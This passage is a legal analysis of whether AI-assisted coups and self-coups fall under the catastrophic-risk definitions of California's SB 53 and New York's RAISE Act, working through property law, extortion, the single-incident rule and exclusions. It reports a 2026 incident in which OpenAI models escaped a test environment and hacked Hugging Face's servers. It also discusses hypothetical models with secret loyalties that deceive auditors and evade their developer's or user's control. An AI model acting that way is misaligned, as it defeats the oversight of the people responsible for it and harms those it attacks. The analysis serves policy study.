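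A purge of the civil service is more likely to count as a loss of property, because ordinary officials have more protection under later law than Taylor had. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that public employees have a property interest in keeping their jobs if the law protects them from dismissal without cause. If a leader unlawfully dismissed 15,000 such officials and each lost $80,000 in pay, the total would be $1.2 billion. However, *Loudermill* was about the right to a hearing, many of the officials would find other work, and a purge may take months. Still, a purge is one of the few ways a typical self-coup could plausibly cross the threshold without confiscating or destroying anything.

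### Governmental power in the federal fraud cases

The closest modern authority on whether governmental power counts as property comes from criminal law. Federal mail and wire fraud statutes punish schemes to obtain money or property, and prosecutors have repeatedly tried to use them against people who corrupted a government decision. The Supreme Court has had to decide several times whether the government lost any property as a result.

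*Cleveland v. United States* (2000) concerned Carl Cleveland, a New Orleans lawyer who helped hide the true owners of a truck stop that had applied for a Louisiana licence to run video poker machines. The state issued the licence. A jury convicted Cleveland of mail fraud and other offences, and he received a sentence of more than ten years. The Supreme Court threw out the fraud conviction. The state had received its proper share of the revenue, over $1.2 million in three years, so it could have lost only its choice of whom to license. The Court called this choice "Louisiana's sovereign power to regulate" and held that it was not property.

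In *Cleveland*, the Court also held that an unissued licence was not property in Louisiana's hands, but left open that a business might have a property interest in a licence once it had one. If a new regime revoked an opposition broadcaster's licence, the broadcaster might therefore lose valuable property even though the state would not. That favours counting media closures as property losses, but few broadcasters are worth enough to meet the $1 billion threshold.

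A footnote in the same opinion lists intangible rights that lower courts once protected under the mail fraud statute, including, in a 1984 case, an electoral body's right to fair elections. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *McNally v. United States* (1987) by limiting the statute to property, and a year later Congress restored only the right to honest services. This history makes it difficult to argue that "intangible property" in SB 53 includes a fair election, because "intangible" describes a kind of property, and federal courts had already treated the right to a fair election as something other than property.

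*Kelly v. United States* (2020) applied the point to a clear abuse of office. In September 2013, officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge to punish the mayor of Fort Lee, New Jersey, and lied about why. Ballotpedia's *Kelly v. United States* quotes Justice Kagan's opinion for a unanimous Court, which accepted that they had acted for bad reasons but held that an exercise of regulatory power "cannot count as the taking of property". The officials had decided which drivers could use the lanes, but had not taken the lanes or turned them to private use.

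Three years later, in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a theory that had let prosecutors treat a victim's "right to control" its assets as property. According to SCOTUSblog's *Ciminelli v. United States*, the theory covered schemes to deprive someone of potentially valuable economic information needed for a discretionary decision, and the Court was again unanimous. An AI system that deceived millions of voters would also deprive them of information. But if concealing facts from a party to a business deal does not in itself take property, deceiving a voter probably does not either.

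None of these cases binds a court interpreting SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and they may deserve less weight than they first seem to. In *Cleveland*, the Court relied partly on the rule that ambiguous criminal statutes are read in the defendant's favour, and partly on its reluctance to let federal prosecutors take over matters that states usually police. Neither reason applies to a state law enforced through civil penalties. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally "to effectuate its purposes", a clause that the New York State Senate text lacks. But the purposes in SB 53's opening findings concern AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, with no mention of elections or the seizure of power.

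A court might also apply a broader test under California law. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a case about a stolen internet domain name, a federal appeals court applying California law asked whether an interest was precisely defined, whether someone could control it exclusively, and whether the claimant had a legitimate claim to that control. A governorship arguably passes, because it has defined powers and one holder at a time, and only the winner of the election has a legitimate claim to it. But a governor can't sell the office, leave it to an heir or lawfully use it for private gain, whereas the owner of a domain name can do all three. A court could accept the broader test and still decide that a power held on behalf of other people is not the holder's property. That seems the most likely result, particularly because a court that ruled otherwise would have to put a price on the power to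 govern.

### The cost of rerunning an election

*Kelly* weighs less heavily against the claim that a rerun causes a loss of property. The lane closures required extra work from traffic engineers and toll collectors, and prosecutors argued that the officials had defrauded their employer of these labour costs. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Puts the Brakes on the “Bridgegate” Scandal* (2020) explains that the Court regarded such costs as government property, but only as a by-product of the scheme, whereas the fraud statutes require property to be its object. The opinion, as quoted in Constitutional Law Reporter (2020), describes the labour as "just the incidental cost of that regulation".

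SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover property damage or loss to which a model could materially contribute, even if obtaining property was not anyone's aim. Incidental losses therefore count, and the reasoning that defeated the prosecutors in *Kelly* gives a developer no defence here. The developer could instead argue that a state which pays to rerun an election has not lost the money, because it gets an election in return, as it does with any other. But the state would not have needed a second election without the subversion, and courts commonly measure harm by the cost of repairing it.

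The cost of rerunning an election will usually be too small in any case. California's statewide recall election in September 2021 cost about $200 million, so it would take more than five of them to cross the threshold. Rerunning a national election in a very large country might cross it alone. But a state reruns an election only when someone discovers the subversion and a lawful authority can still correct it, so a completely successful plot would add no rerun costs toward the threshold.

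### What a coup does to economic growth

Erik Meyersson's working paper *Political Man on Horseback* (2016) tries to isolate the effect of military coups on development by comparing successful coups with failed ones. Coups tend to happen in countries that are already in trouble, so comparing countries with and without coups would mislead. Meyersson reasoned that countries with successful and failed coups were both troubled enough for someone to try, and that success often depends on chance. Matching and panel methods gave similar results. Successful coups against democratically elected leaders reduced growth in income per person by about one percentage point a year over the following decade, and also harmed investment, health and education. For coups against autocrats, the estimates were imprecise and sometimes positive.

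The comparison is imperfect because plotters may succeed more often against weak governments, whose economies might have done badly anyway. A failed coup can also damage the economy, for example if the government responds with mass arrests, in which case the comparison understates the total cost.

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson, 2019) estimates how becoming a democracy affects a country's income, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. The main difficulty is that countries often become democratic after a dip in income, so an ordinary recovery could look like a benefit of democracy. The paper addresses this by controlling for each country's recent income and, in another approach, by using waves of democratisation in the surrounding region, which put pressure on a country for reasons that have less to do with its own economy. The various methods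 suggest that becoming a democracy raises income per person by roughly 20 percent over 25 years. The basic model has one variable for whether a country is democratic, so it assumes that losing democracy has an equal and opposite effect to gaining it, but the actual effect may differ.

Uruguay is a good country for a worked example, because it is a stable democracy with a nearly constant population and an economy of around $80 billion a year. Suppose the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without a coup and by 1 percent after one, in line with Meyersson's estimate. If Y is output now, g is normal growth and d is the reduction in growth, the output lost in year t is

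Y × [(1 + g)^t − (1 + g − d)^t].

With Y at $80 billion, g at 0.02 and d at 0.01, the loss is $0.8 billion in the first year, $1.6 billion in the second and $9.1 billion in the tenth. The total over ten years is about $48 billion, or about $34 billion discounted at 5 percent a year. The estimate by Acemoglu and colleagues gives a loss of a similar order of magnitude. An economy that is 20 percent larger as a democracy would be about 17 percent smaller without democracy, or $13 billion a year smaller for Uruguay at its present size.

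Suppose the coup destroys no buildings, and the new rulers take no one's property and keep paying the state's debts and honouring its contracts. Uruguay loses $48 billion of output, but the statutory loss may be zero. Most of the missing output consists of wages that were never earned and factories that were never built, so it was never property that anyone could lose. Some of the loss does reach existing owners, because a company with worse prospects is worth less today, but both laws exclude losses in the value of equity.

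A careful developer could reach a different figure. If Uruguay's houses and farmland were worth $150 billion and lost 1 percent of their value, the damage would be $1.5 billion, provided that a fall in price counts as damage. The original RAISE Act referred to "rights in money or property", which might have supported this kind of argument better. The argument remains uncertain under the present wording, and a developer that would rather not assess coups can reasonably choose the reading that puts the damage at zero.

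The growth estimates also come from coups in which people ran the economy afterwards. AI powerful enough to help someone seize a state might also be producing very rapid growth, so output could rise after the takeover even though citizens had lost any say in how to use that output. There might then be no economic loss.

The threshold is much easier to cross when a regime takes something that someone owns. If Uruguay's new rulers confiscated a private bank worth $1.5 billion, the loss would probably meet it, even though that is only about 3 percent of the output the country would lose over the decade. Physical damage also crosses the threshold easily. An AI model that escaped its developer's control and wrecked a $1.1 billion chip factory would meet the whole definition, though the damage would be less than a fortieth of the coup's cost.

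## The listed conduct, the single-incident rule and the exclusions

A coup that kills 300 people or seizes a $1.5 billion bank meets the definition only if the same incident involves one of the three listed kinds of conduct. Conduct (A), help with a weapon of mass destruction, is the only kind that applies even if a person closely directs the model. Conduct (B) applies only if nobody meaningfully supervises the model, and conduct (C) only if the model escapes someone's control. A coup in which models follow people's orders will therefore usually fall outside the definition.

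### Expert help with prohibited weapons

Conduct (A) covers assistance, so it assumes that somebody is using the model. If plotters asked a model how to make a nerve agent and release it into a parliament's ventilation system, and the model helped as well as an expert could, the incident would satisfy this part of the test regardless of their political aim. Because the wording covers "creation or release", it would also apply to plotters who built a radiological device only to threaten the capital. Whether the incident met the harm threshold would then depend on the chance that they would use the device or that it would go off by accident.

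Few plotters would want a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, because they usually hope to govern the capital afterwards. Conventional weapons would be more useful to them, but (A) doesn't cover expert help with those. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could design autonomous weapons without human workers who might alert others. A swarm of armed drones could kill thousands of people, but expert help in designing it would fall outside (A).

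Gas for controlling crowds is a borderline case, since neither act defines a chemical weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by pumping in an incapacitating gas, which killed more than 120 hostages. If a regime sought help with using a similar agent to clear protesters from a square, a careful developer should assess the request under (A).

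### Crimes and cyberattacks without meaningful supervision

Under (B), a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft counts only if the model commits it with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The word "no" applies to all three nouns, so any one of them, if meaningful, takes the conduct outside (B).

The human involved doesn't have to be well-intentioned. A colonel who reads every target list before his drones fire is supervising them, even if he is committing murder. "Intervention" and "supervision" don't imply an aim of preventing harm, though "oversight" arguably does. And if a criminal's supervision never counted, the condition would exclude hardly any crime committed with a model's help. The drafters also left the condition out of (A), which suggests that they meant to treat directed and undirected models alike only for weapons of mass destruction.

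How much supervision counts as "meaningful" is harder to decide. Suppose a model draws up 5,000 arrest orders and an official approves all of them in an eight-hour day. With less than six seconds for each order, he is hardly exercising judgement, although he could still stop the whole operation. A court might reasonably ask whether he knew enough about what the model was doing to object, and whether he could have stopped it in time. On that test, his approval of the individual orders would probably not be meaningful, but his decision to start and continue the operation might be.

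Giving an order is also different from supervising how the model carries it out. If a general tells a model to disable the election commission's servers and then leaves it to work alone, he has directed the attack, but nobody oversees it, intervenes in it or supervises it. The attack seems to fit (B) even though the model did exactly what he wanted. A developer could object that choosing the target is a meaningful intervention. But the words "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight" support applying (B), because they describe how the conduct happens, not who asked for it.

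This matters more as plotters delegate more, because one person can't watch thousands of agents. Davidson and colleagues also expect advanced systems to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. A plotter who checked on such a system once an hour would review between about one and 15 days' work each time. Conduct (B) could therefore apply to much more of a highly automated coup than of one in which a few officers use a chatbot for planning.

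A cyberattack by OpenAI's models in July 2026 is a real example of thin supervision. During an internal test, the models broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reports that OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, so there seems to have been no meaningful supervision. The models had also evaded their developer's control, so the attack plausibly satisfied both (B) and (C).

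Even so, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The most likely reason is that it injured nobody. A bloody coup under human command would fall short for the opposite reason, because it would cause plenty of harm but involve none of the listed conduct.

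(B) doesn't cover conduct that is not on the list, even if the model acts unsupervised. Neither act defines "cyberattack". Breaking into a voter register or shutting down the system that reports results would surely count. If officials had given the model valid credentials and it altered vote totals, a developer could say that nobody had broken in, though most people would still see changing the data as an attack. Flooding a country with fake videos of a candidate is much further from the ordinary meaning of "cyberattack". CalMatters (2025) reports that critics complained that the definition omits AI's ability to spread disinformation.

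The four named crimes leave out most of what distinguishes a coup from other violence, including treason, insurrection, election fraud, forgery, bribery and kidnapping. The omission of kidnapping matters because plotters often detain the people they want to replace. If unsupervised robots unlawfully held 100 legislators in a hotel, prosecutors in California might call the seizure an assault, because even slight unwanted force can be enough there. In New York, assault generally requires a physical injury, so a seizure that injured no one would not qualify.

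When a robot shoots someone, a court deciding whether its conduct would be murder "if the conduct had been committed by a human" has to imagine a human in its place, with a state of mind and a legal position. A soldier who fires on a lawful order may have a defence, but one who obeys an obviously unlawful order does not. If robot troops fire on a crowd during a disputed handover of power, whether the shooting would be murder may therefore depend on who was lawfully in command.

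### Forcing officials to act

Subverting an election often means making officials do something, such as certify a false count or drop a case. A model could search thousands of officials' emails for secrets and send each official a personal threat. Neither act specifies whose criminal law defines "extortion". Courts would presumably start with their own state's, and the two states treat threats against officials differently.

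Under section 518 of the California Penal Code, extortion includes "the obtaining of an official act of a public officer" through the wrongful use of force or fear. The California Supreme Court traced the history of that wording in *People v. Norris* (1985). The original 1872 section covered only property. In 1933 an appeal court held that blackmailing a judge into making a receivership order was not attempted extortion, because public offices were not property. The legislature added official acts six years later, evidently in response.

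In the case, a prisoner named Wendell Norris pulled a revolver on two deputies taking him to a county jail and ordered them to drive him to San Francisco. The court held that this was not extortion, because an official act has to make some use of the officer's public office, and anyone able to drive could have done what he demanded. The act does not have to be lawful or authorised, and the court relied on an earlier case in which a deputy's illegal arrest counted as official. Forcing an election official to certify a false result should therefore qualify, since only someone with that office can certify it.

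California's model jury instruction on extortion, the Judicial Council's *CALCRIM No. 1830. Extortion by Threat or Force* (2025), covers threats to expose a damaging secret or accuse someone of a crime, as well as threats of injury. Under the instruction, the threat must be the controlling reason for the official's act, so an official who would have falsified the count anyway is not a victim of extortion. Threatening to do something one has a legal right to do is not a threat of unlawful injury, which would help a president who threatens to fire an official he may lawfully fire.

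The instruction refers to making someone "do" an official act, so it is unclear whether frightening an official into staying at home counts. *Norris* gives some reason to doubt it, because the court rejected any suggestion that all interference with law enforcement duties is extortion. Three of the seven justices would instead have decided the case on the ground that a demand backed by immediate force resembles robbery, whereas extortion requires consent, however unwilling. On their view, an armed drone that stood over a minister until he signed a decree might not commit extortion, though it would probably commit assault, which is also on the list.

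New York separates the two kinds of threat. Under the New York Penal Law's *Larceny; defined*, extortion is a form of stealing, so the victim must hand over property. A threat to abuse a public office can count as extortion, and *Grand larceny in the second degree* punishes such a threat severely whatever the property is worth, but the threat must still be made to obtain property. Forcing someone to act against their will is a separate crime, coercion, whose basic form is defined in *Coercion in the third degree*. Under *Coercion in the first degree*, it becomes a more serious felony if the victim violates a duty as a public servant. That describes the pressured election official almost exactly, but the RAISE Act does not list coercion.

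The U.S. Supreme Court reversed a conviction because of this distinction in *Sekhar v. United States* (2013). The general counsel of New York's State Comptroller had received anonymous emails threatening to reveal an alleged affair unless he recommended an investment in a particular fund. Investigators traced some of the emails to Giridhar Sekhar, a partner in the firm that managed the fund, and a jury convicted him of attempted extortion under a federal statute. The Court reasoned that extortion means obtaining property that can pass from one person to another, and a recommendation cannot. Congress had copied the federal definition of extortion nearly word for word from an old New York statute, but had not copied that statute's separate provision on coercion.

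| What the threat obtains | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| A transfer of state money to the plotters | Extortion | Larceny by extortion |
| A false election certificate | Extortion, because only an official can issue it | Probably coercion, which is not on the list |
| A police officer's services as a driver | Not extortion, under *Norris* | Coercion at most |
| An official's absence on the day of certification | Doubtful | Probably coercion |

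A New York court would probably give "extortion" the meaning it has in New York's own criminal law, which has distinguished extortion from coercion for well over a century. There is still a respectable argument for the Californian meaning. New York's legislature copied the list from SB 53, and *Sekhar* itself quotes Justice Frankfurter's remark that a transplanted word "brings the old soil with it". Extortion in New York is also a kind of theft, so listing it alongside theft would be redundant unless it meant something more, though the redundancy could just be a result of copying.

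California's broader crime of extortion also doesn't cover every way of putting pressure on an official. A model that deceives or bribes an official has not used force or fear. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2651. Trying to Prevent an Executive Officer From Performing Duty* describes one separate offence that covers some other threats, but that offence isn't on SB 53's list either. If an unsupervised model extorts a false certificate, the incident satisfies (B) but may cause no deaths or property loss.

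### Secret loyalty and evading control

Conduct (C) is broader than (B) in that it requires no particular crime. A model that evades control and then runs a propaganda campaign satisfies it. The model must evade the control of "its frontier developer or user", but neither act defines "control" or "user".

A model that does what its user tells it to is not evading anyone. This is probably still true if the user has tricked it into ignoring the developer's safety rules, because it was the user who got around the developer. "Evading" suggests something the model does, although one could argue that a model which helps with a coup in breach of its developer's rules is out of the developer's control, whoever caused it. Both acts also list theft of model weights and loss of control as separate safety incidents, so a stolen model that obeys the thief is better described as stolen.

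Secret loyalties are harder to classify. If a rogue engineer or a foreign intelligence service plants one, the model serves somebody with no authority over it while pretending to serve the company. Once the model acts on that loyalty, it is evading the developer's control in any ordinary sense of the phrase. The evasion may begin even earlier, if the model deceives the company's auditors to stay hidden. A developer assessing the risk doesn't need to settle when the evasion begins, because its duties concern incidents that could happen later.

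If the chief executive orders the loyalty, the answer depends on who the developer is. Legally, it is usually the company. The better argument is that chief executives who secretly make the company's model loyal to themselves are not acting for the company, and that a model which hides this from the board and the security team is evading the company's control. Both acts give this reading some support, because they require frameworks to cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. One could reply that a company acts through its officers, so a model that follows the chief executive is under the company's control. The case for evasion is much weaker if the board has approved the arrangement or the chief executive owns the company outright.

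The most dangerous case may not depend on that question, because (C) also covers a model that evades the control of its user. Suppose an army buys a system that is secretly loyal to the developer's chief executive. If the system turns on the government, it evades the control of the army, its user, even if the developer is satisfied with it. The incident then falls under (C), and if it threatens more than 50 casualties, it meets both halves of the definition. A developer that sells models to armed forces therefore has a clear reason to test them for secret loyalties.

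By contrast, if a defence ministry buys robots that are openly loyal to the president, they don't evade their user by closing the legislature on the president's orders. Congress and the courts may have a legal right to stop the operation, but they are not users of the robots. Davidson and colleagues describe a military system whose makers train it to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. If it obeys an illegal order, the failure lies in its design. A lawyer could argue that the state as a whole is the user, and that a system which helps the president break the law has escaped the state's control. But generals, ministers and the president may all use the same system, and a court would have to decide whose authority counted during the dispute the coup had created.

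Conduct (C) therefore covers a hidden loyalty much better than an open one, even when both would help the same person take power. A leader who wanted a loyal system could avoid (C) by demanding its obedience publicly.

### The single-incident rule

The harm must arise from "a single incident", which neither act defines. Harm from successive incidents can't be added together, so the casualty threshold is crossed only if one incident causes more than 50 deaths and serious injuries. A takeover with 30 casualties at the presidential palace, 15 at the state broadcaster and 10 at a later protest has 55 in all, which crosses the threshold if those events are one incident but not if they are three.

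A conventional coup that begins and ends in one night should usually count as one incident, because the same people carry out one plan in one city. A self-coup is harder to treat as one incident. A leader might replace the election commission in March, jail opponents in June, annul a vote in November and rule by decree in January. People may describe this as one seizure of power, but few would call it one incident. Earlier wording also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", and the removal of that phrase makes it harder to argue that a long plan satisfies the single-incident rule.

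Insurance disputes show how hard it can be to count incidents. Many policies limit what the insurer pays for each "occurrence", so after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers argued about whether two aircraft hitting two towers were one occurrence or two. The policies covered about $3.5 billion per occurrence, and juries reached different answers for different insurers because the policies were worded differently. In insurance cases, California courts tend to look for a common underlying cause, while New York courts give more weight to closeness in time and place. Neither approach governs SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but if judges borrowed them, a co-ordinated takeover might count as one incident in California and several in New York.

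The rule can also place the harm and the listed conduct in separate incidents. Suppose a model, without supervision, attacks the telephone network on Monday so that the government can't summon loyal troops. On Thursday, soldiers under human command shoot 80 people. Only the attack is listed conduct, and all the casualties occur on Thursday, so the definition is met only if a court treats the two events as one incident or finds that Thursday's deaths arose from Monday's attack.

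That second possibility helps a regulator somewhat, because harm can arise from an incident long after it ends. If an unsupervised model destroys a city's power station in one night and 60 hospital patients die over the following month, the deaths still arise from a single incident. A coup usually gives the developer a stronger defense, because people make new decisions between the model's conduct and the harm. The regulator would have to show that the shooting on Thursday resulted from the attack on the telephones, which would be easier if the plotters had planned both from the start.

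The single-incident rule is useful because, without it, a developer might have to add up thousands of unrelated frauds committed with its model over several years and treat the total as one catastrophe. The acts that make up a coup would share a common plan, unlike those frauds, but the enacted text relies on the word "incident" to determine which harms count together.

### Publicly available information

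Even a risk that satisfies both halves of the definition may fall under an exclusion. The first exclusion covers information in a model's output that the public can also get "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model, so a developer isn't responsible for repeating what is already published. Much information about coups is. Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968), for example, explains how to choose targets and neutralise forces that might resist. A model that summarised it would be providing publicly available information.

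The exclusion helps a developer much less if the model applies such information to a particular country. A plan that identifies which battalion commanders have debts, when the palace guard changes shift and which judges would co-operate is not publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form", even if every fact in it comes from a newspaper. A developer could answer that a patient reader might have assembled the same plan, but that answer is weak because the public sources contain only the scattered facts.

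The exclusion also applies only to information, so it doesn't cover a model that itself breaks into a server, even if the method is in a textbook.

### Lawful activity of the federal government

Both acts exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The exclusion covers ordinary military and intelligence work, some of which involves cyberattacks and killing. Its wording doesn't exempt unlawful activity, such as a president's illegal self-coup, or anything done by governors, city police or foreign governments, even if they act lawfully.

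The developer is the first to decide what is lawful, because it must assess the risk before deploying the model. At that point no one has closed a legislature or annulled an election, so the developer can only estimate the chance that federal officials will act unlawfully. Under the text, it cannot assume that they won't. But a company that wants federal contracts has a reason not to publish an estimate that the president might attempt a coup.

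The state attorney general decides next. In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and New York's act likewise gives private citizens no right to sue. The attorney general would have to persuade a judge that a federal activity was unlawful, probably while the federal government insisted that it was lawful. The company might also have a Justice Department opinion that the activity was lawful. Both acts excuse a false statement about catastrophic risk if it was reasonable and made in good faith, and relying on such an opinion would help the developer with that defence.

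Courts can answer the question quickly in an emergency, but perhaps not quickly enough. President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled it unlawful on June 2, about eight weeks later. A self-coup could be complete by then. Courts can also change their answer, as the Supreme Court did after upholding the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in *Korematsu v. United States* in 1944. In 2018 it declared that the decision had been wrong from the day it was made.

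Neither act specifies the date as of which lawfulness is judged. The most workable reading is that a developer should apply the law in force at the time of each assessment, since it can't know what a court will decide later. A ruling in the leader's favor after a self-coup would then not excuse the developer's earlier failure to assess the risk. But the developer's next assessment would have to follow the new ruling, so a leader who had captured the courts could make his later activity lawful for the purpose of the exclusion.

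In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad protection from criminal prosecution for official acts. An act can be unlawful even if nobody can prosecute the person who did it, so immunity alone should not bring a self-coup within the exclusion. Backsliding is a more serious gap, because if every step is lawful, the risk from federal activity falls outside both statutes.

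### Other software and material contribution

The last exclusion covers harm caused by a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. In practice, it reassures developers whose models perform minor tasks inside larger systems. If targeting software used in a coup selects the victims and the frontier model only translates the interface into Spanish, the model's developer isn't responsible for the deaths.

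Plotters could make the question harder by dividing the work. If they used one company's model to profile army officers, another's to write the decrees and a third's to run the drones, each developer could claim that its part was small and replaceable. The third company's claim would be implausible, but the other two might succeed, even though the plotters needed all three. In New York, a developer could also rely on section 1427 of the act, which preserves its right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. It could blame the general who gave the orders, for example. SB 53 has no equivalent clause, but it doesn't prevent a Californian developer from making the same argument.

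### Contracts with the federal government

SB 53 has another limit outside its definition of catastrophic risk. Under section 5(d) in AGORA's copy, the act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. This clause can suspend a developer's duties even if a risk plainly meets the definition.

"Strictly" suggests that the developer must be unable to obey both the contract and the act. For example, if a contract required a secret deployment within two days, the developer might be unable to publish the transparency report that SB 53 requires. A contract that only made a safety test expensive, or that didn't mention testing, would not create a strict conflict, because the developer could still run the test.

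This clause is a problem in a self-coup because the executive branch writes its own contracts. Officials loyal to a president could require a developer to keep a model's military use secret from state authorities, and the developer could then argue that it need not send California the corresponding risk summary. The clause doesn't expressly require the contract to be lawful. A court would very likely refuse to enforce a contract to overthrow the government, but a confidentiality term in an ordinary defence contract would look legitimate and might achieve much of what the plotters needed.

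The New York State Senate text has no such clause, so a federal contract does not automatically displace the RAISE Act. A developer could still argue that federal law overrides it. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and says both statutes could be prime targets.

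## Six seizures of power tested against the whole definition

Two historical events and four constructed cases with fixed numbers show how the parts of the definition work together. The historical events are the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and South Korea's martial law decree of December 2024. For both, we assume that a frontier model helped the organisers plan and that the two laws were already in force. In all six cases, the developer is a large frontier developer, so every duty applies.

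| Case | Harm | Single incident | Listed conduct | Exclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the US Capitol | Disputed: at least seven deaths, an unknown number of serious injuries, and costs of $2.8 million or $2.7 billion | Yes | None | Only for public information, such as maps | Outside |
| South Korea's martial law decree | No: no known deaths, and falls in share prices don't count | Yes, for the decree alone | None | None | Outside |
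| Secretly loyal model in government offices | No: no casualties, $40 million in repairs | Disputed | (C) | None | Outside |
| Altered vote count | No: no casualties, $200 million for a new election | Yes | (B) | None | Outside |
| Coup planned with a model | Yes: 80 deaths | Yes | None | Doubtful | Outside |
| Power grid disabled during a coup | Yes: $1.5 billion in property loss | Yes | (B) | None | Meets the definition |

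The table covers what happened, or what the case describes. A developer would have to apply the same test in advance to what it could foresee, which makes the answer less certain in some cases.

### The attack on the US Capitol

On January 6, 2021, supporters of Donald Trump, who had lost the presidential election, broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the result. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Capitol Attack* (2023) that more than 2,000 people entered the building over about seven hours. They assaulted at least 174 police officers, and the events led to at least seven deaths.

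With seven deaths, the attack would cross the casualty threshold only if at least 44 other people were seriously injured, about a quarter of the number of officers assaulted. About 114 Capitol Police officers reported injuries, according to CBS News, but official reports don't seem to include a count of the serious ones. The US Department of Justice's *48 Months Since the Jan. 6 Attack on U.S. Capitol* (2025) lists about 174 defendants charged with using a dangerous weapon or causing an officer serious bodily injury. This figure matches GAO's count of assaulted officers by coincidence, and a defendant in that group may have carried a weapon without seriously injuring anyone.

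California's Penal Code counts a concussion as a serious injury, and by that test 44 serious injuries are quite possible. They are much less likely under the stricter test in New York's Penal Law. Some of the deaths are also open to dispute. The seven deaths probably include two officers who killed themselves in the days after the attack, and if a court left them out, the threshold would require 46 serious injuries.

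The official cost figures differ by a factor of almost 1,000. In July 2021 the US Department of Justice cited an estimate of about $1.5 million in damage to the building, and by January 2025 it put total losses at more than $2.8 million. GAO's figure is about $2.7 billion. According to a footnote, this includes costs to the police, the District of Columbia and federal agencies, and estimated spending on security and investigations, some of it taken from budget requests.

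More than 37 percent of GAO's total would have to be property damage or loss for the attack to cross the $1 billion threshold. The developer has the better argument that requested funds and security spending don't count, because an agency may never spend the money it requests, and better security against the next attack doesn't replace anything the crowd destroyed. The state could argue that public money spent because of the attack is money lost.

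Even if the harm were large enough, a model that helped the organisers recruit marchers, study the entrances and write speeches would not have engaged in the listed conduct. It would have been working under the organisers' direction, and the crowd committed the assaults. Seditious conspiracy, the gravest charge prosecutors brought, is not on the list.

The later court decisions don't change this result. By January 2025, about 1,270 people had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial, 14 of them on charges of seditious conspiracy. Trump returned to office, pardoned nearly all of the roughly 1,600 people charged, and commuted the remaining sentences. In July 2026, a judge dismissed the remaining convictions of four members of the Proud Boys, a far-right group (Los Angeles Times, *Judge tosses remnants of Proud Boys seditious conspiracy case*, 2026). Another judge did the same for members of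 the Oath Keepers militia on August 4 (The Straits Times, *US judge grants DOJ request to dismiss Jan 6 cases*). That judge wrote that he strongly disagreed with the Justice Department but that it had the authority to drop the cases. Conduct (B) depends on whether an act would be a crime, so it requires no conviction, and a pardon doesn't make the act lawful after the fact.

The developer would have had no duty to assess the risk of such an attack or to report it afterwards, despite the seven deaths. If the model had escaped its developer's control and then helped the crowd, one officer's injury would have been enough to make the loss of control reportable.

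### South Korea's martial law decree

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a televised speech late on December 3, 2024, claiming that the opposition parties contained "anti-state forces". *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026) describes armed soldiers arriving at the parliament by helicopter while citizens, staff and lawmakers barricaded the entrances. Lawmakers forced their way in and voted unanimously against the decree, and Yoon withdrew it within six hours.

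The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It found that the decree had no legal grounds and that he had not followed the required procedures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). In February 2026 a district court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and held that sending armed soldiers to the parliament was itself an act of insurrection. Yoon appealed. The appeal verdict is due on January 26, 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

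In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence against Yoon for bypassing members of his cabinet, falsifying the martial law proclamation and later destroying it, and using his security service to resist arrest. Courts have also convicted several of his ministers. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reports sentences of 15 years for the former prime minister and 30 years for the former defence minister.

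There were scuffles and broken windows at the parliament but no known deaths, and there seems to be no official total for injuries or property damage. The biggest measurable loss was on the stock market, which fell sharply, according to The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence*. The main share index closed about 1.4 percent lower the next day. On a market worth roughly $1.4 trillion, that is a loss of around $20 billion, or 20 times the dollar threshold. Both laws exclude falls in the value of equity, so none of this loss counts. The won also fell against the dollar, and the exclusion mentions only equity, so a lawyer arguing that the decree crossed the dollar threshold would probably start with the currency.

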